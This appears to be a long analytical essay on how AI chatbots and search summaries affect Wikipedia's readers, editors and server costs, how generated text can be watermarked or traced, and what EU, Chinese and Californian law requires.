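Even a chatbot that chooses its sources well may weaken them, because a user who has the answer has less reason to visit the page it came from. Wikipedia depends on those visits because some readers go on to edit or donate, which improves the articles and attracts more readers. Someone who learns a bridge's opening date from a chatbot doesn't see Wikipedia's edit button or fundraising banner.

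Copying an article doesn't use it up, but somebody still has to write the next one. Suppose a volunteer spends two hours finding out when a new bridge opened, and this saves 1,000 readers a minute each, or nearly 17 hours in total. The work is well worth doing, but the volunteer gets almost none of that benefit and will do it only if they enjoy it or like having readers. Economists expect people to produce too little of anything when they do the work and others get most of the benefit. A chatbot that passes the date on to a million more people makes the work more valuable, but it may also weaken the volunteer's reasons for doing it.

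Editors seem to contribute less when they lose their audience. In *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (2011), Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found that when mainland China blocked Wikipedia in 2005, contributors to the Chinese edition who lived outside the block cut their contributions by more than 40 percent on average. The block removed fellow editors as well as readers, so losing readers alone may do less harm.

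### Fewer human readers

Human page views across all Wikipedias fell by 8 percent in 2025, according to Tarkowski and Valdelli, and by an average of 11.7 percent in the first five months of 2026. The 12.4 billion views in May 2026 were the lowest monthly figure since the Wikimedia Foundation began collecting this data in 2015. The foundation warns in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors. It presented a strategy for keeping the encyclopedia from disappearing behind chatbots at its 2026 Wikimania conference, as reported by Claessens (2026), in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?*

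These figures depend on telling people from bots. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* describes a surge of apparent readers from Brazil that turned out to be bots designed to look human. The 8 percent fall in human traffic became visible only after the foundation revised its detection method. The actual fall could be larger if some bots are still being counted as people.

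Visits from search engines have fallen most. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that they made up 48 percent of human traffic in 2022 and 36 percent in 2025. Across the web, Google crawled 2 pages for every visitor it sent to a site in 2020, and 18 by mid-2025. But we can't tell from these figures why people stopped coming. Some may stop at Google's summary, some may ask a chatbot, and others may get their information from videos without searching. The foundation blames both AI summaries and short videos, according to Digital Watch's *Wikipedia faces traffic decline as AI and social video reshape online search*.

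### Isolating the effect of Google's summaries

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) is the best attempt to separate these causes. Google began showing AI Overviews to American users by default in May 2024, but started bringing them to the EU only in early 2025. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. So the paper compares search visits to English articles with those to the same articles in German and French, from December 2023 to December 2024.

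| Articles compared | Average monthly search visits per article, before May 2024 | From May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 499,927 articles in English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| The same articles in German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| 530,873 articles in English | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| The same articles in French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Visits fell in all three languages, perhaps partly because of the season, so the English drop alone would exaggerate the effect of the summaries. English articles kept 84.3 percent of their search visits, while their German versions kept 89.2 percent. Dividing one by the other gives

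0.843 ÷ 0.892 = 0.945

English visits were therefore about 5.5 percent lower than if they had followed the German trend. The French comparison gives 4.8 percent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that visits in the different languages would have kept moving in proportion if Google had not introduced the summaries. As a check, the researchers pretended that the summaries had arrived in March 2024, and found no significant effect. But the result is fairly sensitive to unrelated changes. It remains statistically significant only if those after May were at most 40 percent as large as the largest change before May in the German comparison, or 35 percent in the French one. A comparison with Japanese articles, over a shorter period, gave a fall of 16.5 percent, which supports the direction of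 the effect but suggests that its size depends a good deal on the comparison language.

Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes referrals as a measure. Google maintains that the links in its AI summaries help people find useful pages. Wikipedia is among the sources that AI summaries cite most often, but any visits from those links did not make up for the ones it lost. Reddit may have done better. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study by Zhang and colleagues that found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after the summaries appeared. Reddit pages often didn't rank near the top of ordinary search results, so Reddit had more to gain from a link in a summary.

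The 5 percent estimate probably understates the effect on people who saw a summary, since many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits fell by about 13 percent. Still, a loss of 100 million visits is small compared with the later decline of about 1.6 billion views a month, an 11.7 percent fall to roughly 12.4 billion. Either AI products now divert far more readers than they did in 2024, or other causes matter a great deal. Both are plausible, since Google had extended its summaries to more than 100 countries by early 2025 while video kept growing.

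### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia's editors

The clearest loss of contributions is at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues showing that the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. An early version of that research found no such fall on Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The decline then accelerated, and *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI* (Vincent and Pham) cites a drop of about 78 percent in a single year by late 2025.

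Some of this loss may be harmless. Researchers found that questions on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, became better and more complex as their number fell, so people may mostly be taking the easy ones to ChatGPT. Programmers still solve problems, but many now do so in private chats, where others with the same problem can't find the solution.

In what Vincent and Pham call a "quasi-enclosure", the solutions go into AI companies' private data, and other people benefit from them through better models. This resembles a subscription database, whose owner can shut people out, whereas nobody could have withdrawn Stack Overflow's public archive in the same way. Users may well still be better off than they were with Stack Overflow, as long as companies keep access cheap.

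Evidence that Wikipedia has lost contributors is much weaker. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) examined twelve language editions from January 2021 to January 2024. ChatGPT was available to most speakers of six of these languages, including English, Arabic and Urdu, and unavailable for most of the period to speakers of the other six, including Farsi and Vietnamese. Page views rose in most of the twelve editions after ChatGPT's release, but generally by less where people could use it. The study found no consistent effect on edits or the number of editors. For example, edits rose in Arabic and fell in Urdu, although ChatGPT was available to most speakers of both.

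King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025) publicised this study nearly two years after its data ended. By then Google had introduced its summaries and human traffic had begun to fall, so the study doesn't show how editors responded to either. It could also have missed a moderate effect. For English edits, it estimated a rise of about 5 percent, but the reported uncertainty ranges from a 9 percent fall to a 21 percent rise.

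Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a later study by Lyu and colleagues that compared Wikipedia articles by how closely they resembled ChatGPT's output. Among popular, recently created articles, those most like ChatGPT's output lost more readers. There was weaker evidence that people also edited them less.

Wikipedia may be less vulnerable than Stack Overflow because its contributors have different motives. A programmer posts a question on Stack Overflow because they need the answer, so a chatbot that supplies it removes their reason to post. Someone who writes about a bridge on Wikipedia usually knows the answer already, or enjoys finding out. Reeves and colleagues suggest that the social side of editing may also keep people involved.

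English Wikipedia was losing editors long before chatbots, which makes any new decline hard to interpret. GroupLens' *Kids these days* (2012) reports that the quality of newcomers had not substantially fallen since 2006, but experienced editors were reverting or deleting more of the good newcomers' work, and fewer of those newcomers stayed. Generated text could make this problem worse if it leads editors to distrust beginners, but that harm would be different from a loss of readers.

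The effect on donations is even less certain, because none of these studies measures it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that a site funded by advertising would lose between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month if it lost 100 million visits. Wikipedia carries no advertising, so its loss depends on how many of the missing visitors would have donated.

### What crawlers cost

Crawlers cost Wikipedia money whether or not readers leave. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that rarely read pages cost more to serve, and that the foundation's engineers noticed only a fraction of the requests for them behaved like those of an ordinary web browser. Bots caused at least 65 percent of this expensive traffic but made only about 35 percent of page views, so per page view a bot caused roughly three and a half times as much expensive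 traffic as a person.

The bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media grew by 50 percent between January 2024 and April 2025, largely because of automated programs. This leaves less capacity for surges in human traffic. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and pages loaded slowly for some users for about an hour.

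Nobody has published the share of this load that comes from AI training. Mueller and colleagues attribute most of the growth in requests to bots that collect data for AI training "and other use cases", without separating the two. The 65 percent figure covers all bots, so it doesn't measure the load from AI training alone. Identifying the responsible companies has also become harder. According to Tarkowski and Valdelli, monthly views by crawlers that identify themselves fell from a peak of 5.9 billion in October 2023 to 3.5 billion in March 2026. Views by unidentified bots rose from an average of 0.9 billion a month when tracking began in 2021 to a peak of 4.5 billion in September 2025. Pew Research Center puts all nonhuman views in 2025 at more than 88 billion.

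The foundation may be partly to blame. In a comment on the article by Mueller and colleagues, the editor HaeB pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so even a considerate developer had to fetch them one by one. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that is available in bulk. In its updated policy, the foundation asked that bots download media at no more than 25 megabits per second. At that speed, downloading the collection's 144 million files would take nearly six years if they averaged 4 megabytes each, so the policy was no substitute for a bulk download.

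### When good advice erodes shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) offers a theory of how AI could help each person while harming everyone's shared knowledge. In the model, good decisions require both general and specific knowledge, as when a doctor needs to know about diseases and about the patient. By studying the patient, the doctor learns how to treat them and also adds a little to what all doctors know, but gets no reward for that contribution. If AI gives accurate advice about the patient, the doctor studies less and so adds less to the shared knowledge.

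Shared knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X is the precision of shared knowledge, the model updates it in each period as follows:

1 ÷ next X = 1 ÷ (X + new contributions) + drift

Suppose the drift is 0.1 and people contribute 5 each period. X then stays at 5, because 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 0.2, or 1/5. If AI advice permanently halves contributions to 2.5, X settles at about 3.9. That is a loss of about 22 percent of shared knowledge, which is serious but far from a collapse.

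A collapse requires a vicious circle. Facts about a patient are of little use to someone who doesn't understand the disease, so as general knowledge shrinks, people have less reason to study their own cases and contribute even less. This can end in total collapse only if people's effort responds strongly enough to its rewards. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where the cost of an effort e is e^α/α, α must be below 1.25. Close to collapse, halving the reward would then cut effort to less than a sixteenth of its previous level. If people respond less strongly, shared knowledge can shrink but never disappears, however accurate the AI is. Otherwise, better AI makes collapse more likely, and unavoidable beyond a certain accuracy.

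The model also assumes that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge and, in its main version, that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. It further assumes that everyone in a generation is alike and makes decisions in only one period. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that overlapping generations would change the main results.

In their July 2026 critique, Kallel and El Louadi object that the result depends on how strongly effort responds to AI, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning even when a machine gives good answers. This objection is serious because total collapse requires an extreme response. The model also seems to fit Stack Overflow much better than Wikipedia, because most Wikipedia editors aren't trying to solve a problem of their own.

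Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and similar systems in mathematics and weather prediction. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by extending their model so that AI generates some new knowledge. The same trap remains unless machine-made data can fully replace human effort, although some shared knowledge survives, unlike in the original model. The answer may differ by subject, since progress in biology doesn't supply local facts such as when a bridge opened.

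The critique's other objections concern history, how the model divides knowledge, and the model's remedy. Kallel and El Louadi point out that people have feared for human knowledge since Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, and that they have usually adapted. But they concede that earlier tools mostly stored or transmitted people's reasoning, whereas AI agents can replace it. They call their objection to the model's two fixed kinds of knowledge the most fundamental, because this division counts the skills people lose but cannot include new ones, such as judging a machine's output.

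The proposed remedy, according to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, then a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no company has a reason to make its own product worse. They prefer improving the ways people pool what they learn, which always helps in the model. Wikipedia is one of the largest of these, so the theory gives some support to funding it even if a collapse is unlikely.

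### Lost visits and the duty to give back

People often benefit from not having to visit Wikipedia. If each of the 100 million missing visits would have taken ten seconds longer than reading Google's summary, users save about 280,000 hours a month. Wikipedia made a similar choice when it introduced previews that let readers see part of a linked article without opening it. Reeves and colleagues mention that page views fell persistently afterward. Wikipedia exists to spread knowledge, and a volunteer who wanted people to know the bridge's opening date has succeeded even if they read it elsewhere.

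The argument that developers should give back is weaker when it relies only on lost readers. It requires evidence that fewer readers lead to fewer editors or donations, and that evidence is still limited for Wikipedia. An argument based on server costs avoids this problem because the Wikimedia Foundation pays those costs even if every reader and editor stays. Charging by traffic would also remove the need to identify which requests were for AI training.

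If lost readers do create a duty, that duty should depend on how many questions a company answers rather than how much text it trained on. Google diverts a reader whenever its summary satisfies someone who would otherwise have opened an article. A research institute that trains a model on all of Wikipedia but has few users diverts hardly anyone.

Waiting for proof is also risky, because people who would have become editors but never visited the site don't appear in any statistics, and experienced editors take years to replace. This justifies inexpensive precautions such as prominent links to sources. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also suggest traffic reports that outsiders can audit. Google knows when it showed a summary and whether the user clicked through to Wikipedia, while outside researchers have had to estimate the effect by comparing articles in English and German.

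## Whether generated text can be marked and traced

A developer can record what its models write, but everyone else has to guess whether a model wrote a given text, often with a detector. A mark that stayed with the text would remove much of that guesswork. Plain text is hard to mark, though, because a sentence pasted from a chatbot into a web page is only a string of characters, while a photo has millions of pixels that software can alter slightly without anyone noticing and a file with room for extra information.

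Developers and publishers have four main ways to mark or trace generated text.

| Method | After copying and pasting | Who can read it | What it can reveal about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible notice | Lost unless the person copies it too | Anyone | That they used AI |
| Attached metadata | Usually lost | Anyone with suitable software | Whatever the record includes, such as a name, tool and time |
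| Watermark | Survives, but editing weakens it | Whoever has the key or access to a checking tool | That they used a particular company's model |
| Developer's log | Still matches, often after light editing | The developer and anyone it answers | The account and the whole conversation |

### Notices, metadata and logs

A visible notice is the simplest way to mark generated text because readers need no software to see it. The EU offers publishers three free icons. In user tests, icons with a word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). But whoever posts the text can leave the notice out, as curl's maintainers found when people stopped admitting that they had used AI. Notices therefore work best for publishers with a reputation to protect.

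The best-known standard for recording a file's origin in its metadata (information stored with the file) comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. C2PA software records which tool made a file and how people changed it, then adds a cryptographic signature that exposes any later tampering with the record. The signature proves who signed the record, but not that the record is true.

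Metadata works fairly well for marking a photo or a PDF, but when someone pastes three paragraphs into Wikipedia's edit box, the metadata stays in the original file. Some programs hide special characters in the text itself, but Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) warn in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that such methods can leave noticeable traces. A website can also easily delete the characters.

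Metadata is more useful when a tool submits text directly than when a person copies and pastes it. WikiVault, the Korean translation tool, sends its text directly to Wikipedia and tags each edit, and Wikipedia keeps the tag in the article's history. An AI agent that submits text to a website could identify itself in the same way.

A developer could also keep a log of everything its models write and compare suspicious text with it. Krishna, Song and colleagues tested this with 15 million stored outputs in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (2023). They correctly matched 80 to 97 percent of the texts that another model had paraphrased, while wrongly matching 1 percent of human-written ones. A large company's log would be far bigger and would therefore produce more chance matches.

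A complete log of chatbot answers would seriously harm privacy, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Storing only hashes, which can't be read as text, would help, but anyone with access could still test whether a particular sentence was in the log.

A log also records text that the model produced but didn't compose. If the hotel owner pastes in her own description of the bridge and asks for better punctuation, the reply will consist almost entirely of her words. Someone could also ask a chatbot to repeat a rival's article, then cite the match in the log as proof that the rival had cheated. The EU's code of practice on marking treats logs as a supplement that can't meet the legal requirements alone, according to the law firm PLMJ.

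### How a watermark works

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Normally, a language model gives every possible next token a score, software converts the scores into probabilities, and the system draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, add a bias to this process:

1. The software takes the previous token, say "bridge", and combines it with a secret key to produce a number. The number looks random, but the same token and key always give the same one.
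2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, here of equal size.
3. It raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount.
4. It draws the next token as usual, then makes new lists for the one after that.

Suppose the model gives "spans" and "crosses" a 50 percent chance each, and only "spans" is green. With the boost that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in one of their main tests, the chance of "spans" rises to 88 percent. Readers won't notice, because either word is fine. If the model gives a red word a 99.9 percent chance, such as "Gate" after "Golden", it will still write that word at least 99.3 percent of the time.

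To check a text, software with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the language model. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will pick a green token about half the time. If G of the T tokens are green, the strength of the evidence is

z = 2 × (G − T/2) ÷ √T

which measures how far the count is above half, in standard deviations. For 140 green tokens out of 200,

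z = 2 × (140 − 100) ÷ √200 ≈ 5.7

A text written without the lists would score this high about once in 130 million times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, or about 128 green tokens in 200. A text written without the lists would pass that threshold about once in 32,000 times. They had a small model continue about 500 passages of news-like text for 200 tokens each. The test caught 98.4 percent of the watermarked continuations and flagged none of the human-written ones.

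That false-alarm rate is the watermark's great advantage over detectors, one of which wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English web pages from before ChatGPT. If Wikipedia checked all 7.6 million English articles against one company's key, it could expect about 240 false alarms, or about 2,400 with ten companies' keys. These estimates assume that repeated phrases count only once. Otherwise, an article that used "Barack Obama" forty times could look watermarked just because "Obama" happened to be green after "Barack".

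### Editing, translation and facts

Suppose someone rewrites the 200-token text until only 110 tokens are green:

z = 2 × (110 − 100) ÷ √200 ≈ 1.4

Making the watermark useless takes a good deal of rewriting. Each token's colour depends on the one before it, so the evidence is in pairs of adjacent tokens. If an editor replaces half the tokens at random, about a quarter of the original pairs survive. Those are still 70 percent green, while the rest fall to 50 percent, which gives 55 percent overall, or 110 green tokens in 200. Human writing reaches that score about one time in 13, so the watermark is useless for this text.

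Length can make up for this. At 55 percent green, a text of 1,600 tokens still reaches a z of 4. In a later study, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that after people had thoroughly paraphrased watermarked text, the test needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

Mixed authorship also dilutes the evidence. If someone adds a 200-token watermarked section to a volunteer's 1,800-token article, about 1,040 of the 2,000 tokens will be green, and z is only 1.8. Checking each section separately would find the addition, but running ten checks per article could produce up to ten times as many false alarms.

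Translation replaces every token, so it damages a watermark far more than most editing does. In *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (2024), Zhiwei He and colleagues had a model answer in one language and then translated the answer into another. Detection of the watermark fell to about the level of guessing. Someone who wants to remove a watermark can translate the text in a minute, without knowing how the watermark works.

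Factual writing offers fewer choices of words. A model can vary how it describes a bridge's appearance, but it can't vary the bridge's name or opening date without making a mistake. The watermark is therefore weakest in the words that editors most need to check, and a list of bridges with their dates might carry almost no watermark. The texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test missed included a passage the model had apparently memorised and a sports report full of dates and times. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger or more advanced models tend to have fewer likely choices for the next word. The 98.4 percent success rate of 2023 came from a small model, so it may be too high for today's models.

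An attacker can also learn the pattern by studying many watermarked texts. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev did this for under 50 dollars in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), and could then remove or forge watermarks with an average success rate above 80 percent. Forgery may be the worse problem, because it could make an honest writer's work look generated.

Basing each list on several earlier tokens makes the pattern harder to learn but the watermark more fragile. If an editor changes one token in ten at random, about 81 percent of the evidence survives when each list depends on one earlier token, and 59 percent when it depends on four.

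### Watermarks in Gemini and ChatGPT

Google DeepMind uses a method called SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues describe. It chooses each token through a tournament instead of boosting half the vocabulary. The system draws several candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities and pairs them at random. A secret key and the previous four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The candidate with the higher score in each pair wins, with ties broken at random, and the winners go on to another round with new scores. The last one left becomes the next token.

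A single round between two candidates shows why this needn't change the model's writing overall. Suppose "spans" and "crosses" are equally likely, and "spans" scores 1 while "crosses" scores 0. At least one of the two candidates is "spans" 75 percent of the time, and whenever that happens, "spans" wins. For another four-token context, the scores may be reversed, which favors "crosses". Over many contexts, each word still appears half the time. But the winners' average score is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for text written without the key, and a checking tool can measure that difference in a long enough text. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds.

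Google then tested the watermark on users of its chatbot Gemini. The system sent a random share of questions to a watermarked model and an equal number to the ordinary one. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01 percent and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02 percent, and neither difference was statistically significant. Google then put the watermark into general use in Gemini. In a separate test on a smaller model, the watermark slowed text generation by 0.57 percent.

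This is very good evidence that a company can watermark text with little extra computation and without annoying its users. The live test measured only users' ratings, so we learn little from it about how many of those responses anyone could still recognise after a person had edited and posted them.

OpenAI followed in October 2026. It is adding an invisible watermark called textGrain to eligible ChatGPT text and to text from its coding tool, Codex, in the EU, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. Businesses that build on its models can opt in anywhere in the world. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI's own tests found that editing can weaken the watermark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology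 with significant limitations, and says that researchers will get access to the company's checking tool first.

Companies' claims about robustness are hard to compare. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no widely accepted benchmarks exist, so companies will at first rely on their own tests. A fair comparison would need to test each watermark on the same texts, with the same amount of editing and the same false-alarm rate.

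### Traces in models trained on watermarked text

Training a model on watermarked text can leave a measurable trace of the watermark in that model. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had one of Meta's Llama models write about 100,000 questions and answers and used them to fine-tune an earlier Llama model. They varied the share of examples that carried a watermark. The fine-tuned model became slightly more likely to produce the watermark's green tokens, and the researchers could measure this effect by checking hundreds of thousands of tokens.

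When the researchers had access to the second model's parameters, they found the trace even if only 5 percent of the training examples were watermarked and they didn't know which examples the model's developer had used. A result that strong would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. When they could only send the model questions, as with most commercial chatbots, they needed roughly 10,000 questions, and at least 10 percent of the training examples had to be watermarked.

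The trace is weaker under some conditions. It was much weaker when the researchers tested the model in a different language from the watermarked text. Further training on human-written text also weakened it. The odds of a trace that strong arising by chance went from one in a quadrillion to one in 100 million, which is still overwhelming evidence. The trace was very strong when the green list depended on one earlier token, but close to what chance would produce when the list depended on four. SynthID-Text used four earlier tokens in its published experiments, so it may leave a much weaker trace, although Sander and colleagues tested other methods.

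These experiments covered only fine-tuning. A web corpus mixes human-written text, unmarked generated text and text watermarked by several companies, so each company's watermarked text would probably make up a much smaller share than it did in the experiments. The method is therefore better suited to catching a rival that copied a chatbot's answers in bulk than to measuring how much generated text from the web a model was trained on.

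Companies have selfish reasons to watermark their models' text. A developer can use its watermarking key to find that text in a new web crawl and leave it out of training, and it may be able to show that a competitor trained on its output. This doesn't help Wikipedia's volunteers get credit, because their text carries no watermark.

### What the law required by December 2026

Laws in the EU, China and California all require some marking of AI output, but only the first two cover plain text.

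| Law | In force from | Covers plain text? | Main duty of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market | Yes | A machine-readable mark and a way to check for it |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Yes | A visible notice, plus metadata in files |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | No | Hidden marks, and the option of visible ones, in images, video and audio |

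The EU requires companies that provide generative systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it. Separately, anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text informing the public on matters of public interest must visibly disclose that they used AI. This disclosure duty lapses if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to PPC Land (2026), the review must at least include fact-checking. The exemption is sensible because it rewards publishers for doing work that they would otherwise leave to readers and volunteers.

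The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that companies must mark summaries, substantial rewrites, and text that mixes human and machine writing, but not corrected grammar, translations, computer code or very short outputs such as image captions. The guidelines aren't binding, but regulators will probably follow them.

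Each exemption is reasonable by itself, but together they cover much of the text that causes trouble. Companies don't have to mark machine translations, even though these can seriously harm small Wikipedias. A generated pull request may consist mostly of unmarked code. Many Wikipedia editors write as a hobby, so the disclosure duty doesn't apply to them.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. It requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Freshfields explains that images and video generally need both a watermark and signed metadata, but free-form text needs only one mark because it can't carry metadata. The European Commission says about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Companies that break the law itself can be fined up to 15 million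 euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The code does less to help people read the marks. Companies must normally offer a free checking tool, but PPC Land reports that for text they may restrict it to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, independent researchers and civil society organisations. The Wikimedia Foundation would probably qualify, but an individual volunteer might not. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, under which companies must make the means of checking available to people who may come across the content.

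Companies that sign also have until 2 February 2027 to make their checking tools work together. Until then, an editor with access might have to try each company's tool in turn.

The EU rules protect users' privacy fairly well. A mark should show that a machine wrote the text, but not who asked for it. Companies must also delete any text submitted for checking as soon as the check ends.

China's rules rely more on visible notices. Chatbot providers must put a notice at the beginning or end of generated text, at a suitable point within it, or beside it on the screen. Files must also contain metadata identifying the provider and the content, and online platforms must check for it and warn readers. Users can ask for text without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep related records for at least six months. China's rules therefore make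 it easier than the EU's to trace a text to a person.

California's law applies to providers with more than a million monthly users, but it does not require them to mark the text their chatbots write. The legislature postponed the law's start from January to August 2026.

### Which marking duty is feasible now

It seems reasonable to expect large chatbot companies to watermark longer passages of text by default, wherever the user lives. Google has shown that this adds little burden. OpenAI's watermark currently covers ChatGPT users in the EU, but a student in Ohio can paste unmarked ChatGPT text into the same English Wikipedia article that a student in Lyon is editing. A company that extended its watermark worldwide might still lose some users to a rival that didn't.

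A watermark would mostly help catch careless people. Someone who pastes five paragraphs from a chatbot because they don't know Wikipedia's rules will leave most of the words unchanged. The watermark would then give editors a much better reason to act than suspicious phrasing, which they aren't supposed to rely on alone. It wouldn't show whether the text was accurate, or help catch someone who translated it first.

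Watermarking also can't cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. SynthID-Text and the green-list method both change how software picks the next token, and a person running the model on their own computer can use different software. Researchers have tried training the watermark into the parameters instead, but Gu, Li and colleagues found in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) that further training on ordinary text removes it. The EU encourages companies that publish such models to build in marking anyway, according to the law firm William Fry, but it can't make users keep the marking.

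that publish such models to build in marking anyway, according to the law firm William Fry, but it can't make users keep it.

A page without a watermark may therefore still be generated. Suppose 30 percent of new pages are generated, and half of those carry a watermark that an editor can read. An unmarked page then has about an 18 percent chance of being generated (0.15 ÷ 0.85). Editors who treated unmarked text as human would miss many of the pages whose authors deliberately hid how they were made.

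It is harder to decide who may use the checking tools. If anyone can check any text as often as they like, a cheat can keep editing until the watermark disappears, and an attacker can study the results to learn the pattern. If only a few researchers have access to the tools, the people who clean up Wikipedia articles get no help from them. A good compromise would be to build the check into Wikipedia's patrol software and limit the number of requests, so that patrollers could see the result for a new article but couldn't test endless variations of it.

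Agents that post text themselves should also declare it, as WikiVault does. This is easier and more reliable than a watermark because it doesn't depend on word choice, so it works for a single sentence, a translation or computer code. It fails when a person copies the text by hand, and a watermark is useful in that case. A duty to keep complete logs is much harder to defend, since it would require storing everyone's conversations to catch a small number of people.

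### Proving that a person wrote something

Since generated text is so hard to mark, an alternative might be to mark human writing. Honest authors would have a reason to cooperate, and nobody would need to control open-weight models. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began offering a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. The mark relies largely on the author's word, which may be enough for a novelist with a reputation to protect but is weak evidence from an anonymous account.

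Software can collect stronger evidence by recording how someone writes. The writing assistant Grammarly has a tool that shows which parts of a document the author typed and which they pasted. A long record of false starts and corrections is fairly convincing evidence that a person composed the text. But someone can read a chatbot's answer on one screen and type it on another, and software could imitate the corrections. The record also exposes every abandoned sentence to anyone who inspects it.

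Another approach is to verify the account instead of the text. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose credentials that let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. These wouldn't stop anyone from pasting generated text, but they could limit how many accounts one person can open, which would have made curl's bans harder to evade.

Requiring contributors to prove that a human wrote their text would burden people who did nothing wrong. Wikipedia lets people edit under pseudonyms, and some have good reason to hide their identity from a government or an employer. A volunteer who has an old phone, or who dictates because of a disability, may not be able to produce the expected record of how they wrote something. Editors might then reject accurate work because its author couldn't provide that proof.

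Proof that a person wrote the text wouldn't show that it is reliable either, since people invented the toaster hoax without a chatbot. The code reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed wanted someone who would answer questions about a change, whether or not AI had helped to write it. A contributor can do this under a pseudonym by keeping one account, citing the source passage that supports each claim, and replying when an editor asks about the bridge's date.

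## Whether developers will act if their rivals do not

A company that watermarks its model's text bears the whole burden of doing so, but any competitor that can read the mark can use it to keep generated text out of its own training data. Considerate crawling has the same drawback, because if a website stays open to crawlers in response, careless crawlers get in too. A developer may therefore agree that everyone should do these things and still decline to go first.

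### Five developers and a watermark

Suppose there are five developers. A developer that marks its text loses 3 units and gives each of the five, itself included, a benefit of 1 unit. Each developer therefore gains 5 − 3 = 2 units if all five mark their text, and 0 if none do.

| Other developers that mark | Gain from marking | Gain from not marking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

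A developer is better off by 2 if it doesn't mark, whatever the others do, because marking costs it 3 and returns only 1. So none of the five marks and they all gain nothing, although each would gain 2 if all five did.

The outlook improves if they face the same choice every year and can see what the others did. Suppose all five mark, and each will stop for good if anyone else stops. A company that stops gains 4 this year and nothing afterwards, while one that continues gains 2 every year. If it values each year's gains at a fraction d of the previous year's, continuing is worth

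2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − d)

which is at least 4 when d is at least one half. If its rivals need a second year to notice, it gains 4 twice, and d has to be at least 0.71. Cooperation is therefore fragile when cheating is hard to see, or when a company expects to win or lose the market soon and cares little about later years.

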